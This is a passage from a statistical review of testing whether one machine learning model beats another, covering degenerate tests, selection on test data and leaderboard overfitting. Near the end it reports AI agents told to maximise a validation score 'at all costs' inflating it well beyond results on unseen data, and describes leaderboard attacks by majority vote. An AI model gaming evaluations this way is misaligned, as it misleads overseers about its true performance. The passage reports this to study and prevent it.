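The amount of noise is also hard to choose, because too little doesn't fix the original problem and too much hides real effects. Dai and colleagues suggest making the tested features useless by shuffling them across examples, then choosing the smallest noise and training share that keep the rejection rate on the shuffled data at or below 5 per cent. This procedure did well in their simulations but not in *Zipper*'s (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2023). *Zipper* tested two useless features with 500 observations,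 using ordinary least squares or logistic models with 5 features and the lasso with 1,000 features. The table gives false positive rates at a nominal level of 5 per cent.

| Test | Normal outcome, 5 features | Normal outcome, 1,000 features | Binary outcome, 5 features | Binary outcome, 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation without a repair | 0.1% | 16.7% | 0.6% | 19.9% |
| Added noise | 10.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% | 38.6% |
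| Two-split | 4.6% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Zipper | 3.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 5.6% |

The first row shows both kinds of error. With few features, the useless ones mainly make the full model less accurate, so the test almost never favours it. With 1,000 features, the test favours the full model far too often. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures in the second row to the choice of noise level. Even with a good noise level, two analysts with the same data and trained models can get different p-values.

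### Partly overlapping test sets

The two-split test is reliable, but it loses the benefit of pairing because it evaluates the two models on different examples. If the models' losses have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, splitting the test set makes the variance of the estimated gap 20 times as large. Using half the examples for each model doubles the variance, and losing the pairing multiplies it by another 10.

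Chen and colleagues' Zipper test lets the two parts overlap. It uses cross-validation and divides each test fold into two equal-sized sets that share a proportion τ of their examples. The full model's average loss comes from one set and the reduced model's from the other. If the two models are identical, their losses on the shared examples cancel, and only the unshared examples contribute noise. Setting τ to 0 gives the two-split test, while setting it to 1 gives full pairing and brings back the degenerate case.

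The normal approximation now depends on the number of unshared examples. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving about 50 unshared examples in each set, counted across all the folds, and capping τ at 0.9. With 500 examples, this gives τ = 0.89. The models must still approach their best predictors at the rate that Zhao and Williamson require.

Zipper's standard error includes only the noise from unshared examples. This is correct when both classes have the same best rule. In the nested comparisons that Chen and colleagues study, one class contains the other, so equal risk implies the same best rule. The standard error would be too small if the classes had different best rules that happened to be equally good. With a loss correlation of 0.9 and τ = 0.9, the false positive rate would then be about 12 per cent. Chen and colleagues also give a variance formula for confidence intervals that includes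 the shared examples. Using it in the test would bring the rate back to 5 per cent but reduce power somewhat.

### Testing a whole class of models

Cecil and Mentch ask whether a class of models contains one at least as good as any model in rival classes, for example whether linear models can match random forests on a given problem. They train one model from each class and apply the ordinary z-test. The result applies to a whole class only if the risk of its trained model comes within a small tolerance ε of the lowest risk in the class as the sample grows.

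Only the class under test has to meet this condition. If that class contains an optimal model, no trained rival can beat it, and a badly trained rival only makes the test more conservative. But a badly trained model from the class under test can make the class look worse than it is.

Cecil and Mentch demonstrate this with an outcome that is the sum of three independent features and noise. One class of linear models leaves out the second feature and the other leaves out the third, so by symmetry the two are equally good. They compare training sets of n/2, √n and the cube root of n observations, and test on the rest. When the training set is much smaller than the test set, the test rejects too often even in very large samples.

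The decomposition above gives the false positive rate. The best rules differ here, so s doesn't vanish, but the excess risks can still be too large relative to the standard error. With √n training observations, both shrink like 1/√n, and the false positive rate of a nominal 5 per cent test stays at about 15 per cent as n grows. With ∛n training observations, the excess risks shrink more slowly than the standard error, and the rate approaches 50 per cent. With n/2 training observations, the rate approaches 5 per cent.

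Their tolerance in this simulation was one millionth. With √n training observations, the typical excess risk falls to one millionth only when n is about 16 trillion. (Their formula adds the tolerance to the cut-off of 1.645, where it has almost no effect. To allow for a risk gap of ε, an analyst has to subtract ε from the mean loss difference.)

Cecil and Mentch's repair replaces the trained model from the class being tested with the model in that class that best fits the test data, but keeps the original standard error. This can only make the class look better, so the test rejects less often. In the mean example, the class of constants contains 0, so its best constant on the test data always does at least as well as 0, and the test would correctly never reject the class.

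The repair works only when the analyst can find the best-fitting model in the class, which is easy for linear regression but not for random forests. Cecil and Mentch also saw excess false positives with random forests. They compared forests trained on subsets of six features, three of which mattered, with forests trained on all six, using 200 observations and a nominal level of 10 per cent. When the signal was at most twice as strong as the noise, both the single-split and the cross-validated tests rejected the correct set of three features more than 10 per cent of the time.

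### Repeated splits and a baseline

Averaging over many train-test splits uses more of the data, but it brings the degenerate case into comparisons between trained models too. Fava proves a central limit theorem for such averages. The target is the average risk of the models trained on those particular splits. The theorem requires that the loss on a new example settle down to that of some limiting model, at any speed, and that the losses not have very heavy tails. If each of M random splits tests on a share π of the n examples, the variance of the average is approximately

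(σ²/n) × (1 + (1 − π)/(πM))

where σ² is the variance of the limiting model's loss. With a third of the data used for testing, the factor in brackets is 3 for one split and 1.07 for 30 splits. For cross-validation it is exactly 1, because every example is tested equally often.

Nadeau and Bengio's rough approximation gives the same formula. Fava's theorem shows that the formula becomes accurate in large samples when the target is the risk of the trained models, but the theorem doesn't make the formula valid for a claim about training methods.

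When two models approach the same rule, the variance of the limiting loss difference is zero. The theorem then shows only that the error in the estimated gap shrinks faster than 1/√n. It doesn't give the error's distribution, which the analyst needs for a confidence interval.

When cross-validation is used in the mean example, each fold's average serves as test data once and helps determine B's prediction in every other split. With two folds, the standardised error happens to follow the normal curve exactly. With ten folds, it is strongly skewed, and a one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit overstates A's average lead in about 29 per cent of data sets instead of the intended 5 per cent.

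Fava's solution is for comparing a new model with a simple baseline, such as predicting the sample average for everyone. It starts with a one-sided test of the null hypothesis that none of the trained models beats the baseline:

1. For each split, subtract the baseline's mean loss on the whole sample from the trained model's mean loss on the held-out part. These averages cover different examples, so their difference has a positive variance even if the two models are identical.
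2. Divide each difference by its standard error, keep those that favour the trained model, and add up their squares.
3. Estimate the covariances between the differences, which arise because the splits share examples. Simulate normal draws with the same covariances and reject if the observed sum exceeds 95 per cent of the simulated sums.

If this test rejects, the analyst reports the usual normal interval for the average gap; otherwise, the analyst extends the interval to include zero. For example, an interval for the new model's lead that runs from 0.001 to 0.005 would become 0 to 0.005. When both models converge to the best available rule, the extended interval covers the nearly zero gap, and the test wrongly rejects, leaving the interval unextended, only about 5 per cent of the time.

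The interval is wider than necessary when the new model is worse than the baseline. It can be too narrow when the new model is slightly better and its lead shrinks as the sample grows, because the first test may reject while the normal approximation is still poor. Fava's more cautious version lets the analyst use the normal interval only if at least one model beats the baseline by a margin fixed in advance. This protects against overstating a small lead but lowers power.

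### Older versions of the problem

The degenerate case also arises in econometrics, in Quang Vuong's 1989 test, which compares two statistical models by the difference in their log-likelihoods on each observation. If both model classes have the same best distribution, the variance of that difference goes to zero and the normal approximation fails. Vuong therefore proposed first testing whether the variance is zero, with a test based on a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. The analyst uses the z-test only if this test rejects zero variance. Fava's method similarly uses a first test to choose which interval to report.

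In forecasting, the problem arises whenever the larger model contains the smaller one. For example, a researcher might test whether interest rates improve on a forecast of no change in an exchange rate. If interest rates are useless, both models have the same best forecast. Pitarakis (2020) explains in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* that the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic then both go to zero.

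Todd Clark and Michael McCracken worked out the correct distributions for several statistics of this kind. The distributions are not normal, and they depend on the number of extra predictors and on how much of the data went into the first forecast. Outside special cases they also depend on unknown features of the data, so researchers have to find the cut-offs by simulation.

In 2007 Clark and Kenneth West suggested a simpler correction, which adds the squared distance between the two forecasts to each loss difference. In the mean example this distance is b², so the corrected difference is

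D_i + b² = 2bY_i

The shift towards A disappears completely, and the statistic is normal in large samples. When a researcher updates the forecasts over time, the statistic is only approximately normal. The corrected test checks whether the larger model's extra information points in the right direction, so a rejection doesn't mean that the trained larger model has the lower risk.

Pitarakis instead averages the two models' squared errors over partly different periods, a method closely related to Zipper. The smaller model's average might cover all the forecasts, while the larger model's covers the first 90 per cent. If the two averages cover shares λ₁ and λ₂ of the forecasts, the variance of their difference under the null hypothesis is proportional to |λ₁ − λ₂|/(λ₁λ₂), which is positive unless the shares are equal. Shares close to 1 and to each other give the most power, but if they are too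 close, few forecasts remain to support the normal approximation. The method also allows for predictors that drift slowly over time, as many economic series do.

Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White avoided degeneracy in 2006 by changing the null hypothesis. They compare forecasting methods that always train on the same number of recent observations, so estimation error never disappears and counts as part of each method's performance. If B always predicts the average of the last 100 outcomes, its expected excess risk stays at 1/100. With a true mean of 0, A is the better method, and a test that favours A is correct. The two methods are equally good when the true mean is 0.1, because A's error from ignoring the mean, 0.1² = 0.01, then equals B's error from estimating it. This test suits someone choosing a forecasting method, but it can't show whether the extra predictors carry information.

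### What the repairs cost in power

To compare power in the mean example, suppose now that the true mean is not 0, so the best rule in B's class beats the best rule in A's, and that B has learned the mean accurately from a large training set. The table shows the smallest true mean at which a one-sided 5 per cent test on 10,000 normally distributed outcomes favours B 80 per cent of the time.

| Test | Smallest detectable mean | Main drawback |
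|---|---|---|
| Clark–West correction | 0.025 | Applies to nested models under squared loss |
| Paired z-test without a repair | 0.05 | Unreliable when the best rules coincide |
| Overlapping periods, shares of 1 and 0.9 | 0.11 | Standard error assumes nested models |
| Zipper, τ = 0.9 | 0.13 | Standard error assumes a shared best rule |
| Added noise, ρ = 1 | 0.16 | The noise level is hard to choose |
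| Two-split | 0.27 | Loses the benefit of pairing |

The last four tests need a larger mean because they keep the noise at a fixed level, so they can detect only risk gaps of order 1/√m or larger. The risk gap in this example is the square of the mean, so the smallest detectable mean shrinks at the rate m^(−1/4). Halving that mean takes 16 times as many test outcomes, compared with four times as many for the Clark–West correction.

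Experiments with trained networks show similar differences. Dai and colleagues compared the tests in simulations with 10,000 examples, tuning both on shuffled data. In the hardest comparison, the one-split test had 89 per cent power and the two-split test had 19 per cent. They also applied the tests to 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as normal or showing pneumonia. When they masked the left lung, the one-split test gave a p-value of 0.026 and the two-split test gave 0.21. When they masked the right lung, the p-values were 0.021 and 0.065. Both lungs probably contain information about pneumonia, so the two-split test most likely missed two real effects.

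## How much does choosing a model on the test data raise the error rate?

Every test described so far assumes that nobody used the test data to decide which models to compare. Suppose a laboratory tries ten candidates on the test set, all exactly as good as a fixed baseline, and compares the best scorer with that baseline. A one-sided 5 per cent test can then have a false positive rate of 25 to 40 per cent, and a larger test set doesn't lower it. If each new candidate depends on earlier scores, the rate can approach 100 per cent. Studies of real benchmarks have mostly found that reusing test data has a small effect on measured accuracy, but a small effect can be enough to make a difference between models statistically significant.

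### Where the proof fails

Suppose the laboratory already uses classifier A and has ten candidates to replace it, B₁ to B₁₀. D̄_j is the mean loss difference between A and B_j on the test photographs. If the laboratory chooses one candidate before seeing the test results, the expected value of that candidate's D̄_j is the true risk difference.

The equality fails if the laboratory picks the candidate with the largest D̄_j. That candidate may be good, or the test set may happen to contain photographs that suit it. On average, the largest of several noisy values is at least as large as the largest true value:

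E[max D̄_j] ≥ max E[D̄_j]

If all ten candidates have the same risk as A, the right side is zero and the left side is positive, so luck alone makes the winner look better than A. The standard error doesn't account for picking the winner, because it measures how much the mean would vary if the same candidate were tested every time.

Choosing on separate validation photographs avoids this problem. The choice then doesn't depend on the test data, so the winner's loss differences on the test photographs are still independent draws with the right mean. The false positive rate is therefore 5 per cent whichever candidate wins, even if the laboratory searches through a million. The winner's validation score overstates its performance, but the test doesn't use that score.

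### The best of ten

If the ten z-values are independent, the probability that the largest one is above the one-sided 5 per cent cut-off of 1.645 is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

The z-values would be independent if the laboratory tested each candidate against A on a different set of photographs. On a shared test set, all ten differences contain A's losses. If A happens to do badly on these photographs, every candidate looks good at once. The ten z-values then have a positive correlation ρ, and each behaves like √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) V_j, where U is a standard normal draw that all ten share and V_j is a separate one for each candidate. For a given U, the probability that all ten stay below 1.645 is

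Φ((1.645 − √ρ U)/√(1 − ρ))¹⁰

For ρ = 0.5, this averages 0.75 over U, so the false positive rate is about 25 per cent. The next table gives the rate for larger searches and a higher correlation.

| Equally good candidates | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 12% |
| 30 | 79% | 40% | 15% |
| 100 | 99% | 56% | 19% |

With 1,000 photographs, 8 per cent of them discordant, the standard error is 0.9 points. Even if none of the ten candidates is truly better than A, the best of them leads A by an average of 1.4 points if the differences are independent and 1.0 point if their correlation is 0.5. With 100 times as many photographs, these leads and the standard error all shrink to a tenth of their size, so the false positive rate stays the same.

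### Why similar candidates inflate less

Ten near-copies of one classifier get nearly the same score, so picking the best of them adds little luck. For right-or-wrong scores and equal risks, the correlation has a simple formula. Suppose each candidate and A differ in correctness on a share d_A of items, and any two candidates do so on a share d_B. Subtracting one candidate's loss difference from another's cancels A's loss, which gives d_B = 2d_A(1 − ρ) and therefore

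ρ = 1 − d_B/(2d_A)

If both shares are 8 per cent, ρ is 0.5. If the candidates differ from each other on only 1.6 per cent of items and the other share stays at 8 per cent, ρ is 0.9 and the false positive rate for the best of ten falls to 12 per cent.

This helps only if the candidates are more similar to each other than to the baseline. If all the models, including A, become more alike, the winner's lucky lead shrinks in percentage points, but the paired standard error shrinks with it and ρ stays at 0.5.

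Real differences between candidates also reduce the inflation. If one is clearly the best, it will score highest on almost any test set, so luck has little influence on the choice.

### Checkpoints, settings and prompts

Researchers often select on the test data without thinking of it as a search, though each checkpoint or training run they compare is another candidate. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives several examples from widely used software. The official example program for the PyTorch library scores an image classifier after every pass through the training data and keeps the checkpoint that does best on ImageNet's validation images. Researchers also report their final results on those images, because the labels of the official test set are not public. The developers of BERT, an early language model, trained it several times on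 the smaller tasks of the GLUE benchmark and kept the run with the best score on the development set.

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure the effect. In each run they made a new split of the data, trained one type of model with 30 random settings, and picked the model with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy. The gain is the difference between these two models' test accuracies. The table shows three of the five benchmarks, each with 240 runs across eight types of model.

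| Benchmark | Average gain, by type of model | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 41% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 13% |

When there was no gain, both methods had nearly always picked the same settings. Fregonara and colleagues consider the gains mild because most were smaller than the variation in accuracy from one run to the next. But that variation includes the effects of new data splits and retraining, which play no part in a test of two finished models on the same items. Suppose such a test uses 10,000 photographs, and only one of the two models is right on 5 per cent of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then 0.22 percentage points. If choosing on the test data gives one model a false lead of 0.12 points, the average gain on CIFAR-10, the false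 positive rate of a one-sided 5 per cent test rises to about 13 per cent.

Their stronger argument is that test tuning hardly changed the rankings when every type of model was tuned that way. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent, nearly equal models swapped places. This makes sense because luck then helps both sides. If each side picks the best of ten, and all twenty models are equally good and every pair is equally similar, the false positive rate falls below 1 per cent. The luck no longer cancels out when one side has more candidates or more varied ones. Fregonara and colleagues agree that comparing a test-tuned model with a validation-tuned one is unfair.

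Prompt tuning is the same kind of search. A program may write many versions of the instructions for a language model, score each on the benchmark and report the best score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the score of the prompt that happened to win from the performance to expect on new questions after running the same search again, and call the gap the winner's curse. In their experiments with eleven language models on MMLU-Pro, accounting for this selection could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default one.

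### Metrics, subsets and extra test items

Selection can also occur when a researcher compares only two models, both fixed in advance. If a benchmark has 20 separate subject areas and the models are equally good in all of them, B will have a significant one-sided lead in at least one area 64 per cent of the time. A researcher who reports only that area is choosing the best of 20. Trying several metrics on the same items has a similar but usually weaker effect, because the metrics tend to agree.

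Adding test items until the result is significant is another form of selection. Suppose the laboratory compares two equally good classifiers on 1,000 photographs. Whenever the difference isn't significant, it adds another 1,000 and tests again on all of them. The table shows how often a two-sided 5 per cent test finds a significant difference at least once.

| Maximum number of tests | False positive rate |
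|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

The photographs are still independent draws, but the laboratory checks the results as it goes and stops when z happens to be far from zero. If it is willing to continue indefinitely, it is certain to get a significant result eventually. Sequential tests avoid this by using stricter cut-offs.

### Learning from earlier scores

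In the best-of-ten example, all the candidates existed before the laboratory saw any scores. For k such candidates and n test items, the largest gap between a test score and the true accuracy is at most of order √((log k)/n), so even a very large search inflates the best score only a little. This bound comes from adding up the small probabilities that each candidate's score is far off.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains why the argument fails when each new model depends on earlier scores. Only k models are submitted, but many more could have been. A test score can take n + 1 values, and each value could lead to a different next model. After k rounds there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possibilities, a number whose logarithm is roughly k log n. The bound therefore grows to about √(k log n/n).

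A simple procedure comes close to this limit. Suppose the correct labels are coin tosses, so that no model can truly be right more than half the time. A competitor who sees only test scores can do the following:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50 per cent.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 4,000 items, the kept lists agree with the hidden labels 50.6 per cent of the time on average. This slight advantage is luck, and a majority vote amplifies it. If k is 400, about 200 lists remain and their vote scores about 57 per cent, which is nine standard errors above chance, but the vote is right only half the time on new items. The best single list would score only about 52 per cent on the original items.

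More generally, the vote's expected score is approximately Φ(0.56√(k/n)), so the false gain is about 0.23√(k/n) when k is much smaller than n. Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles this gain. With 1,600 lists, the score is about 64 per cent. Only the final submission depends on earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt ran this attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 random labels. The public leaderboard scored submissions on 4,000 of them, and the final submission's score there was far too good. On the other 8,000 labels, the submission did no better than chance.

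In a contest to detect Higgs bosons on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the data reserved for the final ranking. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

### Early studies of reused benchmarks

These results led researchers to expect that repeated use would make popular benchmarks unreliable. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, but the models kept nearly the same order. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one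 point on the new one. The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, had found the same pattern.

These experiments can't fully separate the effect of harder images from that of overfitting that affected all models equally. Kaggle's data avoid this problem because most competitions randomly split their test items into a public part for feedback and a private part for deciding the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. They found little overfitting, typically less than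 one point of accuracy even among the leaders. Most of the exceptions had small test sets or public and private parts that were not comparable. One had 90 public test items, and another had about 4,000 items from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

These findings are more reassuring about accuracy than about significance tests. In one competition with 59,657 public test items, the public scores of the leading submissions were about a percentage point too high. If exactly one of two models was right on 5 per cent of the items in a test set that size, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 0.09 points. If overfitting raised one model's score by half a point, that would be more than five standard errors. In most of the competitions examined closely, the gaps between public and private scores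 were also larger than chance would predict, especially among the top 10 per cent of submissions. However, these calculations are unreliable because the submissions are related.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation for the small effects, which is that models tend to get the same images right and wrong. Across 66 ImageNet classifiers, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images on average, compared with 62 per cent if their errors were independent. By the standard bound, researchers could test about 257,000 models fixed in advance on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95 per cent chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold. But one point is a wide margin when researchers compare models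 that differ by a few tenths of a point, and similarity to the baseline also shrinks the standard error of a paired comparison.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Stronger evidence of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, which rates models from people's votes between pairs of answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many variants there and publish only one model's score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper's conference version adds that the one model made public after this testing ranked second.

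The size of the resulting advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues give about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for twenty in their main text. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation drew ratings from a bell curve with an arbitrary width, which determined the answer. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, used identical variants to isolate luck, and argues that choosing a truly better variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark.

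Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena points out that the two confidence intervals overlap. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the gap is about 1.1 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. But a company that publishes its best result benefits from such chance differences. With the same amount of noise, the highest-rated of 27 identical variants would be rated about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's smaller estimate implies about half as much noise in each rating.

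LMArena also says that the bias soon disappears as new votes arrive. New votes are unbiased because they played no part in the selection, but the old votes still affect the rating if the site averages the two. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to label the model's rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. A rating based on 2,000 old and 2,000 new votes would still contain half the original bias.

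In its first reply, LMArena said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this doesn't prevent cherry-picking, because a company can release whichever variant scored highest. He is right about the comparison between companies, because a rival that submits only one model can't select a lucky score.

### AI researchers and many ways to win

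Blum and Hardt suggested that ordinary reuse does little harm because researchers mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best, and so learn little about individual test items. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related idea with AI agents that repeatedly used a validation set while developing models for eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. In another experiment, a fresh agent largely matched the original results after reading a description of the winning method that was at most 32 tokens (word pieces) long, which is too short to include details about thousands of validation items.

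The results were very different when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on data the agents never saw. The experiment shows how much deliberate exploitation can inflate a validation score, but because these agents could use the validation items themselves, it is weaker evidence about agents that see only scores.

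The idea that researchers react only to clear improvements also works less well when a benchmark has many criteria, because a model can be the best for some weighting of the tasks without being the best overall. More submissions therefore produce useful feedback. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the test set needed for a reliable leaderboard grows like log k for a fixed number of criteria. If the number of criteria also grows like log k, the test set may need to grow like √k.

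They demonstrated the problem on four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their attack submitted thousands of random "routers", programs that send each question to one of two language models, and then combined the routers by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard showed a router's average score only if it set a new record. The other showed a router's scores on every task unless an earlier submission had already matched or beaten it on all of them.

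| Average over four benchmarks | Only new records | Task scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and new test items (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Attack ranked first on reused items but not on new ones | 49% | 95% |

The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often ordinary development runs into this problem. But their results mean that the reassuring studies of image classifiers and Kaggle competitions may not apply to benchmarks that publish many scores, because those studies mostly involved a single score.

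### Test items in the training data

A model can also depend on the test set without any selection, if test items leak into its training data. Suppose B has memorised the answers to 10 per cent of the items and would otherwise have got a tenth of those wrong. Its measured error rate is then one percentage point too low. If A and B have the same true error rate and differ in correctness on about 8 per cent of items, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level favours B about 30 per cent of the time with 1,000 items and 97 per cent of the time with 10,000. Unlike the advantage from picking the best of ten, the advantage from leaked items doesn't shrink as the test set grows, so a larger test set with the same share of leaked items makes a false positive more likely.

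Training on other examples from the same source is different, because the test items remain new to the model. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 per cent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. If it does, the model is better at Arena questions, though perhaps not at those other users ask.

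## Which tests stay valid when the winner was picked from many models?

To keep a test's stated error rate, a researcher can test the highest-scoring model on items that played no part in choosing it, or use all the items with a stricter cut-off that accounts for every model in the search. Both methods work when all the candidates existed before anyone saw a score. When new candidates depend on earlier scores, whoever holds the test data has to limit what each score reveals. None of these methods helps if the model trained on the test items.

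### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

Suppose again that the laboratory has classifier A, ten candidates to replace it and 1,000 photographs. It can split the photographs at random into two halves, find the candidate with the largest lead on the first half, and run the ordinary paired test on the second. As with separate validation photographs, the false positive rate stays at 5 per cent for any number of candidates, and the winner's lead on the second half is an unbiased estimate of its true lead. This guarantee covers only one use of the second half, because if the laboratory chooses another candidate after a disappointing result, the second half has influenced the choice.

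Splitting the data reduces power because the standard error on each half is √2 times as large and the wrong candidate may be picked on the first half. Suppose one candidate is better than A by three standard errors, as measured on all 1,000 photographs, the other nine are exactly as good as A, and the z-values have a correlation of 0.5. The better candidate is then picked on the first half about 90 per cent of the time, and the test on the second half confirms it in about 68 per cent of those cases. The table compares this with two joint corrections, which use every photograph both to pick a candidate and to test it.

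| One-sided 5% method | Cut-off for z | Finds the better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate named in advance | 1.645 | 91% |
| Maximum-statistic bootstrap | 2.45 | 71% |
| Bonferroni | 2.58 | 66% |
| Choose on one half, test on the other | 1.645 | 62% |

Splitting does better than Bonferroni in very large searches because its cut-off doesn't rise with the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, one of which is better by five standard errors, splitting detects the better one about 92 per cent of the time and Bonferroni about 87 per cent.

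### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of candidates. With ten candidates and a level of 0.05, the laboratory calls one better than A only if its p-value is at or below 0.005. Each candidate that is only as good as A passes with probability at most 0.005, so the probability that at least one of them passes is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, however the candidates are related. The number of candidates has to include every one the laboratory scored, even those it abandoned.

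Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but can reject more hypotheses. The laboratory sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first failure. If the three smallest are 0.002, 0.0054 and 0.006, Holm rejects all three hypotheses, while Bonferroni rejects only the first. Suppose k₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least k₀ hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the k₀ true hypotheses to have a p-value at or below 0.05/k₀, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. Holm's threshold for the winner is the same as Bonferroni's.

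Stricter cut-offs rely more on the far tail of the normal curve, where the approximation is worse. With right-or-wrong scores, seven discordant items that all favour one candidate give z = 2.65, which passes the Bonferroni cut-off of 2.58. If the risks are equal, the probability of that split is 1 in 128, or about 0.8 per cent, which is more than the 0.5 per cent the cut-off is meant to allow. The exact McNemar test needs at least eight discordant items to reach significance at the 0.5 per cent level.

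### The maximum-statistic bootstrap

Bonferroni is too strict when the candidates resemble each other, because it ignores the correlation between their scores. The maximum-statistic bootstrap estimates how much stricter than usual the cut-off needs to be:

1. For each candidate, calculate the mean loss difference from A, its standard error and z.
2. Centre the differences by subtracting each candidate's mean from all its loss differences. No candidate now has a lead.
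3. Draw 1,000 photographs with replacement and use the same draw for all ten candidates.
4. Recalculate the ten z-values from the centred differences and record the largest.
5. Repeat thousands of times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off.

Any candidate whose original z is above the cut-off counts as better than A. Using the same draw for every candidate preserves the correlations between them. Studentising stops the candidate with the noisiest scores from determining the cut-off.

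For ten candidates with a correlation of 0.5, the cut-off is about 2.45, compared with 2.58 for Bonferroni. At a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 2.1. The guarantee holds only in large samples, and like any bootstrap, the method cannot account for rare items missing from the test set.

Both corrections make the test valid, but the winner's measured lead is still too high on average. A safe lower limit is the lead minus 2.45 standard errors. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey derive intervals that are valid given which candidate won, and estimates that are equally likely to be too high or too low.

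### White's reality check and its successors

Economists face the same problem when they compare a benchmark forecast with many alternatives. Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests the null hypothesis that no alternative has a lower risk than the benchmark. Deborah Kim (2021) explains how it sets the cut-off in *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability*. Under the null hypothesis, each alternative may be as good as the benchmark or worse, and the distribution of the largest score depends on which ones are exactly as good. White sets the cut-off by assuming that all of them are. Making an alternative worse can only lower the largest score, so this cut-off is high enough in every other case too. Because the losses come in time order, the bootstrap resamples blocks of neighbouring periods.

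The reality check loses power when the list contains hopeless alternatives. If a researcher adds 90 of them to ten serious ones, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the cut-off for a studentised maximum rises from 2.45 to about 3.05. The chance that an alternative better than the benchmark by three standard errors passes then falls from 71 to 48 per cent. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement studentises the scores and, when calculating the cut-off, treats alternatives with very low scores (a z below about −2 with 1,000 observations) as worse than the benchmark. Most of the hopeless alternatives then have almost no effect on the cut-off.

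Kyungchul Song proposed a hybrid test in 2012 to detect some differences that both of these tests tend to miss. It adds a second statistic, which is the smaller of the largest lead and the largest deficit among the alternatives. The test rejects the null hypothesis if either statistic exceeds its own cut-off. Kim shows that the test's false positive rate can exceed 11 per cent at a nominal level of 5 per cent.

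Her example has two alternatives with independent scores. The first is as good as the benchmark and the second is far worse. The largest deficit is therefore very large, so the second statistic equals the first alternative's z. But the bootstrap calculates the cut-off c as if both alternatives were as good as the benchmark. Then the statistic would exceed c only if one z were above c and the other below −c, which has probability 2(1 − Φ(c))². If this statistic gets half of the 5 per cent level, that probability must be 0.025, so c is 1.22. The first alternative's z exceeds 1.22 about 11.2 per cent of the time, however much data there is.

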